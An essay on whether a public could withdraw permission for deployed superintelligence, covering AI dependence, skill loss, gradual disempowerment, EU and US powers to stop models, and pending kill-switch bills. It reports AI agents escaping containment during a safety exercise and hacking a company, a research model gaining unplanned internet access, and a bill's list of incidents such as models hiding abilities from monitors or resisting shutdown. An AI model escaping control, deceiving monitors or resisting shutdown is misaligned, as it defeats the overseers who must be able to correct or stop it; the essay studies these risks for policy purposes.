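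Barnett's employer, MIRI, campaigns for restraint. The *Summary* (2026) of its research agenda concludes that the only acceptably safe course is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. The institute's aims may have influenced which developments Barnett treats as dangerous and how he rated them, but they don't affect whether a terabyte of weights is easy to copy. His measures could also appeal to people who want superintelligence, since voters would have more reason to approve it if the controls already existed. Such tools also have support within the industry. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development.

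Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or measure whether a model could produce a dangerous successor by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, since clearer signs might come too late. A skeptic could answer that this advice would be equally sound in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend or how much research to forbid. The objection is stronger against limits on research than against a register of chips, which would cost little even if nobody ever needed it.

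Given the same uncertainty, officials who promised voters that they could later revoke their authorization of superintelligence could not honestly say how long that promise would hold. An end date would not solve this, because a ten-year permission could expire years after someone had copied the weights.

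## Observed dependence on AI and shifts in political power

A government that could find every chip might still leave a superintelligence running, because hospitals could no longer manage without it or because its owners had become too powerful to confront. Nobody can observe either problem with superintelligence yet, but firms and individuals already rely on weaker AI, and AI companies already spend heavily on elections. This is some evidence of how both problems might begin.

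### What firms and users already rely on

Software companies have gone furthest in relying on AI. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive estimated that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the company's projects, and Google's said the figure there was well over 30%. In its filing to go public, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that AI wrote 90% of its code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In an amended version, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

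The three companies may have counted differently, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. Still, an order to stop using Claude would remove most of Anthropic's programming capacity. It would also affect safety work, because Claude now helps evaluate models and audit security. If officials asked the company whether Claude was safe to keep running, Claude would have helped prepare the answer.

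Heavy use is different from dependence, though. Office workers who ride the elevator every day may still be able to climb the stairs. The filing's figures do not measure how well Anthropic's engineers could work without Claude, or how long they would need to understand code they had not written.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's financial commitments at roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, compared with $131 billion on hand. These commitments are hundreds of times what Germany paid its utilities for the nuclear phase-out. Contracts might excuse some of the payments if a government banned the service, but then the loss would fall on the suppliers who had built the data centers and on their lenders. All of them would have a reason to oppose a withdrawal.

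Outages show what happens when an AI service stops without anyone deciding to stop it. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT was slow or unavailable to many users for more than ten hours after a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers. On November 18, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Neither outage caused a lasting crisis, but people could simply wait for service to return, so the outages are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent withdrawal. The second outage also showed that two competing services can fail together, which matters to anyone planning to use one as a backup for the other.

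A longer interruption came in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools that disguise their location. In the economists' later analysis of 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Programmers could evidently do without the AI of 2023, but some avoided the ban even though they had been using ChatGPT for only a few months.

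Some users are attached to a particular system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many saying they missed its warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A tiny minority had helped delay the withdrawal by six months, even though a newer model was available. A public that switched off superintelligence could expect more resistance, because no equivalent would be available.

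### Evidence that people lose skills

If people could no longer do the work themselves, withdrawing permission for AI to do it would cause far more than inconvenience. The best-known measurement of whether people lose skill after using AI comes from four Polish clinics that introduced it for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative fall of 21%.

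This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those that used AI, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients also differed between the two periods. The result justifies a controlled trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill doctors lose or whether they would regain it after a few weeks without AI.

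Two controlled experiments found that people can learn less when they use AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with math over four 90-minute sessions. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did much better on practice problems than students without it, but scored 17% lower on exams they took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it.

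The students and programmers were studying something new, so they had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Over several decades, that failure may matter more to a society. If a public withdrew an AI system soon after introducing it, experienced doctors and engineers could take over. Thirty years later, most would have retired, and their successors might never have learned the work.

### The enrichment paradox

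In *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026), Park, Kim and Han, electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, model mathematically how such losses might build up. The title adapts an idea from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize a population of predators and prey. In the model, better AI can similarly leave people less capable.

The model follows two quantities. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

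α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. α sets the speed of learning, and ε, usually 0.01, is a small capacity to relearn from almost nothing with teachers or manuals. The second part represents forgetting, at a speed set by β. In a second equation, delegation rises when the AI's ability, K, exceeds human skill, and rises faster when other people are delegating too.

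A society in this model can settle into one of two stable conditions, in which people either keep their skills and delegate nothing or delegate everything and have no skill left. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability, K, where 1 means that the AI matches human experts. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. Skill fell most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. Under other plausible settings, the threshold was between 0.82 and 0.92.

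To compare real systems with this threshold, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional tests by the scores of human experts. The ratio averaged 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If their model is right, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. Nobody has measured a general collapse of human skill since then. That may be because skills take years to fade or, as Park and colleagues allow, because test scores overstate what AI can do at work. Either way, a government could not use the threshold as an early warning.

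Park and colleagues also predict that lost skill would return extremely slowly, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation supports this less than they suggest. They estimate the recovery time as roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α. But relearning speeds up as people regain skill, and with the AI switched off, the equation gives only about 4.6/α for a society to go from no skill to half of full skill. Their sensitivity test also casts doubt on the estimate. When they made ε 25 times larger, recovery time fell from 77.8 time units to 28.0, far less than the 25-fold drop the estimate implies.

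The speed of recovery relative to loss depends on α and β. With values fitted to international school mathematics scores, climbing from no skill to half of full skill takes about twice as long as falling from full skill to half, so the loss is far from irreversible. The greater obstacle to recovery in the model is that people keep delegating as long as good AI is available. Switching off the AI would remove that obstacle, but the public would have to get by with very little skill in the meantime.

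Simulations tested rules that reserve a share of tasks for people working without AI. K was 0.90, and the AI failed at random 5% of the time.

| Share of tasks kept free of AI | Average skill in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Keeping 20% of tasks free of AI, or one working day in five, raises skill by 92%, but the result is still less than a third of full skill and below the 0.5 that the authors treat as resilient. Of the AI-free shares they tried, only 40% brings skill above 0.5.

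The model's outputs are hypotheses. Park and colleagues acknowledge this about the threshold, arguing that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse. The evidence for the rates is also weak. They took the finding that 38% of airline pilots failed certain tasks in a simulator as a 38% loss of average skill, although a pilot can narrowly fail a test after losing very little skill. They also counted the Turkish students' lower scores as forgetting. Their largest test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model fitted these scores well, but so would many explanations based on other changes that occurred as internet use spread.

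One extension of the model does bear on superintelligence. People might respond to AI by moving to work it cannot do, as they often have with earlier machines. When the simulated people had two skills, moving to the second helped as long as AI was good only at the first. Once AI was good at both, people lost both skills. Superintelligence would outperform everyone at nearly everything, so people would have few other skills to fall back on. It would also be beyond the model's scale, which ends at 1, the point where the self-reliant condition stops being stable.

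### A reversibility threshold for institutions

Institutions can lose abilities even when their members are competent. A ministry that has relied on AI to negotiate budgets for twenty years may still employ good economists but have no procedure for negotiating one without it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that institutions have a "reversibility threshold". An institution above the threshold could rebuild its expertise through ordinary budgets and hiring, but below it, rebuilding would cost so much more than leaving decisions to AI that no institution would find it worthwhile. People would still vote and legislatures would still pass budgets, but nobody could challenge the AI's recommendations.

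Sahoo traces the loss to governments' habit of focusing on visible crises. Each emergency takes money and staff from the offices that do long-term work, and constant interruptions drive the experts out. In Sahoo's equations, institutions lose up to 8% of their capacity each year through delegation and another 9% if they leave it unused. At the full combined rate, capacity halves in less than four years. The simulation increases delegation gradually and reaches the threshold after about 18 years. A public right to challenge AI decisions, together with rules that direct attention to serious long-term problems, delays this only to about year 25, while separate, protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about year 38.

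These dates come from a simulation with uncertain inputs, and no one has observed an institution cross such a threshold. One of the works Sahoo cites for the 9% figure, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about short-term memory, not how fast government offices lose expertise. The idea of a threshold is more useful than the dates, because Sahoo lists signs that officials could track, including how long experts stay in preventive work, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and whether agencies can coordinate without AI. The public could require these figures before each vote on renewing its permission.

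Sahoo also warns that a formal right to object can make matters worse. People who see their complaints in a public register may assume that somebody is considering them, even if the reviewers are AI systems and almost no complaint succeeds. A right to revoke consent could have the same effect if it reassured voters and nobody checked that it worked.

### Votes without leverage

Dependence on AI would make voters reluctant to withdraw their consent. They might also lose the power to make a government carry out the withdrawal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that this loss of power could happen without a coup, an AI rebellion or any sudden advance in technology.

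Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments and companies serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy, and another is that they do the work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made rulers more responsive. A government that mistreats its people risks strikes, unpaid taxes, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

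Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as police and soldiers, and AI could remove each of these needs. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax AI profits instead of wages. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders, and surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from people who no longer paid for the state or defended it. Competition would push companies and countries in this direction, because those that kept people in charge could fall behind those that didn't.

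If AI took most jobs, a common proposal is to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people who once supported the state would then depend on it, and officials could threaten to cut their payments. Citizens who wanted to revoke an authorization of superintelligence might have to ask the government to shut down its main source of revenue, which also paid for their own food and rent.

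This is an argument about incentives, supported by history and by comparison with oil states. No country has yet been transformed by AI, so Kulveit and colleagues don't claim to have observed the process in one. People in 2026 still do most of the world's work and pay most of its taxes. Some of the relevant quantities could be measured, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages and the share of police and military work that requires human cooperation.

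In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib dispute the comparison with oil states. They point out that the theory of rentier states applies to countries that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. In a typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on them for tax, and those citizens could threaten to stop production. Norway has enormous oil wealth but remains responsive to its voters. People with a guaranteed income would also be customers, so companies would still have a reason to make what those people wanted.

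Norway is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and still relies on its citizens' work and taxes. The power to threaten to stop production would also lie with the AI's owners, which might be a handful of companies. Goldstein and Salib reply that concentrated ownership could even help voters, because a majority could easily vote to tax or seize a single company, and politicians would win elections by promising to do so. This fairly describes how democracies treat rich minorities, as long as the company obeys the law. Goldstein and Salib accept that politics might be very different if the government itself owned one dominant AI.

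Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects mistakes. Voters can remove whoever is in charge when they see things going badly, even if they don't know the best policy. This requires less of voters than understanding a superintelligence, though Rost doubts that people could judge even the results of a system so far beyond them. Correcting mistakes this way also requires that the people harmed make up the electorate. Goldstein and Salib would consider giving votes to AI systems that have goals of their own, but they warn that someone could copy such voters cheaply and use computing power to win an election. They suggest capping the AI share of the vote. Without a cap, AI systems could outvote humans in a referendum on whether to switch those systems off.

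### AI in campaigns and lobbying

Companies and campaigners can already use AI to influence voters. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments in which people discussed an election with a chatbot that favored one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. A larger British study, published in *Science* the same month, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims.

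Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which voters might not do during a campaign, and opposing campaigns can use the same tools. A company would still have an advantage if the vote concerned its own product, because hundreds of millions of people already consult chatbots and a developer facing revocation could adjust what its chatbot told them about the vote. None of these studies found a company doing so. But voters deciding whether to keep a superintelligence might well ask it for advice, an influence that was absent when Italians voted on nuclear power.

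AI companies don't need advanced technology to lobby. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favors stronger safeguards. AI companies don't always lobby for the same thing, but their interests would be much more closely aligned on a proposal to shut down all of their most advanced systems.

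The technology industry's political spending has not always succeeded. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, even though large technology companies had supported it. The public can still defeat the industry, or at least find allies in government who will. But the evidence from campaigns comes from companies that persuade and pay politicians in familiar ways, so it cannot show how a company would behave if it no longer needed to persuade anybody.

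### Whoever controls the system

If a legislature withdrew its permission and the developer refused to comply, the government would normally fine the company, then send the police and, as a last resort, the army. The blogger Michael Dickens thinks this would fail. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), he argues that after superintelligence arrives, people would keep their civil liberties only if its controllers allowed them to. Today the most powerful person in the world is not much more powerful than the tenth most powerful, so others can unite against anyone who goes too far. A superintelligence could give its controller enough power to defeat everyone else combined.

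This would be true whether the controller was a company, a dictator or an elected government, and even if the system faithfully did what its controller wanted. Making AI obedient would not protect the public from whoever controlled it. A generous controller might respect a vote to withdraw consent, but the public would then be relying on the controller's goodwill, which non-domination rules out.

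In Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and with employees' support they can overrule the trust set up to oversee it. The company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The share arrangement is lawful, and governments can still regulate Anthropic like any other company. But if Dickens is right, who holds those shares could one day matter more than the result of an election.

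His argument faces two good objections. Many companies in several countries are developing AI, so no single one may get far enough ahead to defeat all the others. Superior force has also often failed to produce political control. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not govern either country without enough local cooperation. This second objection depends on rulers needing people's cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need.

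Dickens considers preserving a balance of power by giving everyone a personal AI and improving it in steps small enough that no new version could defeat all the copies of the previous one combined. A developer who kept a new version for itself then couldn't defeat everyone else's AIs. He gives this plan a 1% to 10% chance of working. It would need an international agreement, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down anyone who broke the rules, so he would rather governments used the same tools to pause development.

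Evidence from today's AI is a reasonable guide to how people would behave around a superintelligence, because they would still grow attached to it, neglect their skills and lobby for their interests. It is least helpful for judging the machine's own strength. No company in 2026 could defeat a national army, and we can't tell from companies' obedience to courts today whether they would obey if they could safely refuse. Waiting for better evidence would be a poor plan, since the first clear case might be one in which a public tried to withdraw its permission and failed.

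### Opposition before and after deployment

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks scenarios of gradual decline are unrealistic because they tend to portray people as passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he criticized Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers for describing forces that strengthen AI's hold and almost none that would weaken it. People have organized against technologies that threatened their work or status. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also differ in their laws, labor markets and politics, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere in the same way.

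Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", a turning point at which people expect superintelligence so strongly that they act before it exists. Their reaction might stop or redirect it, so a prediction of disaster can help prevent the disaster. He points to early signs such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI. The workers at risk are now often skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than weavers did.

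Opinion polls and local politics give this some support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion in US data center projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. However, residents objected mainly to noise, water use and electricity prices, and a company can often build in another county.

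Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power for decades. The Luddites failed to stop the factories after the British government sent thousands of troops and made breaking machines punishable by death. His examples also fit refusing AI before deployment better than revoking consent afterward. People who expect to lose their jobs to a machine have good reason to resist it before it arrives. Once it is in use, others depend on it for their income or health, and he predicts that they could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc. He adds that some may love the systems themselves, citing a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days. The protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o were an early and very mild case of such opposition from users.

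Public hostility is therefore a check on AI companies, but it is likely to be most effective while the state still needs its citizens and few of them need the technology. If a public authorized superintelligence and turned against it twenty years later, the opposition might be larger and angrier than today's protesters but have much less power.

### Keeping withdrawal affordable

An institution can partly choose how dependent it becomes on an AI system, because it can adopt the system and still prepare to lose it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. They recommend independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and transitions that staff have tested in advance. Each makes an interruption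 less disruptive and makes it easier for people to take back the system's tasks.

Aviation already does some of this. Autopilots do most of the flying, and the US Federal Aviation Administration encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are quiet. Park and colleagues suggest that other professions hold similar drills. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a week each month, with the system available if a patient was in danger. Staff would stay in practice, and administrators would learn how many extra nurses a withdrawal would require. If the results were public, voters could see what they would give up through revocation before they had to decide on it.

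A backup also has to be independent of the system it replaces. In the Cloudflare outage, a company that had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude could have lost both. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about safeguards that share communications or infrastructure. A second superintelligence would not work as a backup if a government withdrew permission for all superintelligences. Whatever replaced them would have to run essential services long enough to avoid the equivalent of a termination shock.

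Even a well-prepared hospital could not keep a human team ready to do something no human has ever been able to do, such as designing a new treatment every week for each patient's cancer, so those patients would lose their treatment. Fallbacks would also not stop an owner who refused to obey. And they cost money every year, mostly for staff doing work that the AI could do faster, so a government that never needed them would be under constant pressure to cut them.

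## Laws, pauses and proposals that would let a public stop deployed AI

Fallbacks make a withdrawal bearable, but someone needs the authority to order one. By December 2026 the European Union had given its executive, the European Commission, a standing power to take AI models off the market. The US government had no law written for that purpose, but it stopped two models in June. In both places officials hold the power, and voters can influence its use only by persuading those officials or electing a government that replaces them.

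### The European Union's control of its own market

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. Although this is called a request, a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and that they apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

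According to guidance from the European Commission, its AI Office will first hold technical discussions with a company and take formal measures only if those fail. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

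Ordinary people cannot start this process. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission, but the Commission decides what to do. It can act only for reasons connected with broken rules or serious risk. If Europeans no longer wanted a superintelligence that complied with the Act, they would need a new law. A million of them could petition the Commission to propose one, but the Commission could decline.

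The Commission's power also covers only models on the EU market. SpringLex's annotated copy of the law, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly cut off its European customers. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have saved, and someone running a private copy at home isn't supplying it to anyone. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which governments would probably be least willing to give up.

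### How the United States stopped a model in wide use

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but said it would comply.

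The department lifted the controls 18 days later. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable came back worldwide. Mythos returned only for government-approved US organizations, according to Newsday (2026).

This is probably the closest anyone has come to revoking permission for a leading model that people were already using, and in practice it worked. Anthropic controlled access to the models, it obeyed an order it thought mistaken, and its customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor's. A superintelligence that had no substitute, or whose weights had leaked, would be much harder to stop with a similar order.

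The government's legal right to do this was much less secure than its practical power. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes as novel the department's claim that export law covers a model itself. The department had also advised since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

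The public had no part in the decision and could not easily judge it. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Users learned from Anthropic that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor. Similarly, people could not check whether Lazar's litter constable had the authority he claimed.

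Officials also used the stop to bargain. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lists what Anthropic agreed to do before the controls ended: look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. A public that could stop a superintelligence might likewise get better terms without having to keep it off, but in June the Commerce Department negotiated in private.

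Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for permission to launch it widely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that this made government approval before release an established practice, though no law required it.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Anthropic had asked for a public, statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and members of Congress have proposed several. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its AI bills. None of the five proposals below had become law by early December.

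| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | What would prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Building or using superintelligence | The system meets the bill's definition |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of an advanced model | The developer lacks approval |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model | The government finds it dangerous |
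| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | Release of a model, or a dangerous model in an emergency | Unacceptable risk, or serious and immediate danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A model in commercial service | One of four kinds of incident |

The first proposal, summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. An agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison. A separate pause on advanced AI would last until the agency had rules in place, so the agency, not voters, would decide when the pause ended. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the ban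 itself permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This threshold is much lower than outperforming all humans at essentially everything, and a November article in the magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalize AI already in use. If so, it would withdraw permission for products that millions of people rely on, which its supporters may not intend. The agency would also have to prove that it had destroyed every copy of a banned system, which nobody yet knows how to do.

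*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the summer's practice into a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version provides for public reports on new models, outside verification and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to a summary from her office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

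Approval before release is valuable because refusing a model is least disruptive before anyone depends on it. But a regulator that is good at reviewing models before release may be slow to revoke approval afterwards. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must do for the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until 2023. The company was entitled to a hearing, and courts would probably expect something similar for an AI developer.

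The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a full draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improved, which would withdraw part of its permission for further development. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

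### A bill written for switching off

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, which he introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9917, goes into the most practical detail about stopping a model after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies maintain the ability to shut down their models and cut off users. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after any of these incidents:

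- A person or system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the systems that monitor it or shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not delay the shutdown, and inspectors would check that the company had obeyed. The Secretary would also have to consider whether an order could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill therefore addresses, in some form, all three requirements of revocation: a legal right, a working switch and a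 tolerable state to return to.

However, the bill gives those powers to a government responding to an accident. A change in public opinion is not on its list of incidents, so the Secretary could not use the bill to carry out a vote against a well-behaved superintelligence. It applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, so it would not cover a thief with a stolen copy. It also requires a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown, which helps investigators and makes a mistaken order easy to undo, but the public would need another law to have the model deleted.

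The four incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The developer could argue that this attack does not count because it began as a test. The government could answer that a test is supposed to take place in a controlled environment, and that this one was no longer controlled.

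A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Anthropic's $131 billion on hand would cover the maximum fine for almost 18 years. The fine alone might not deter the owner of a superintelligence, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

### Starting the process from below

None of these bills would let citizens force a decision by collecting signatures. But the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would all leave stronger state laws in place, and about half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot. These include California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. Californians could therefore vote to require developers to shut down a model if the public instructs them to.

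A state ballot measure may be the most direct way for any American electorate to stop deployed AI, though companies could move their work to another state and would surely challenge the law in court. Voters could also use a ballot measure to permit superintelligence, and that would be harder to repeal than an ordinary statute in California, where the legislature usually cannot amend a law passed this way without asking voters again.

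The federal government's main agreement with AI companies gives citizens no such opening. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, is voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors could give voters better information, but a company that signed voluntarily can withdraw. Two weeks before the signing, campaign groups complained in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that companies' earlier commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

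### When a company stops its own model

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

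This is good evidence that a developer can build a fast off switch and that a leading company can survive almost two weeks without its most important work. It is much weaker evidence about whether a public could stop deployed AI. No hospital or business relied on the unreleased models, and OpenAI ran them in data centers under its own control. The company itself chose to stop and when to resume, and it bore most of the cost.

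To stop a superintelligence in wide use, a public would have to overrule the company and interrupt services that millions of people needed. The 35 seconds would begin only after somebody gave the order, and a legislature or referendum could take months to reach that point. No law yet lets anyone outside OpenAI operate the switch. A useful law might require such a switch, authorize a court or regulator to use it, and require them to do so if the public voted against the system.

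### A wait between generations

Some proposals would divide approval into steps, so that the public never has to accept everything at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

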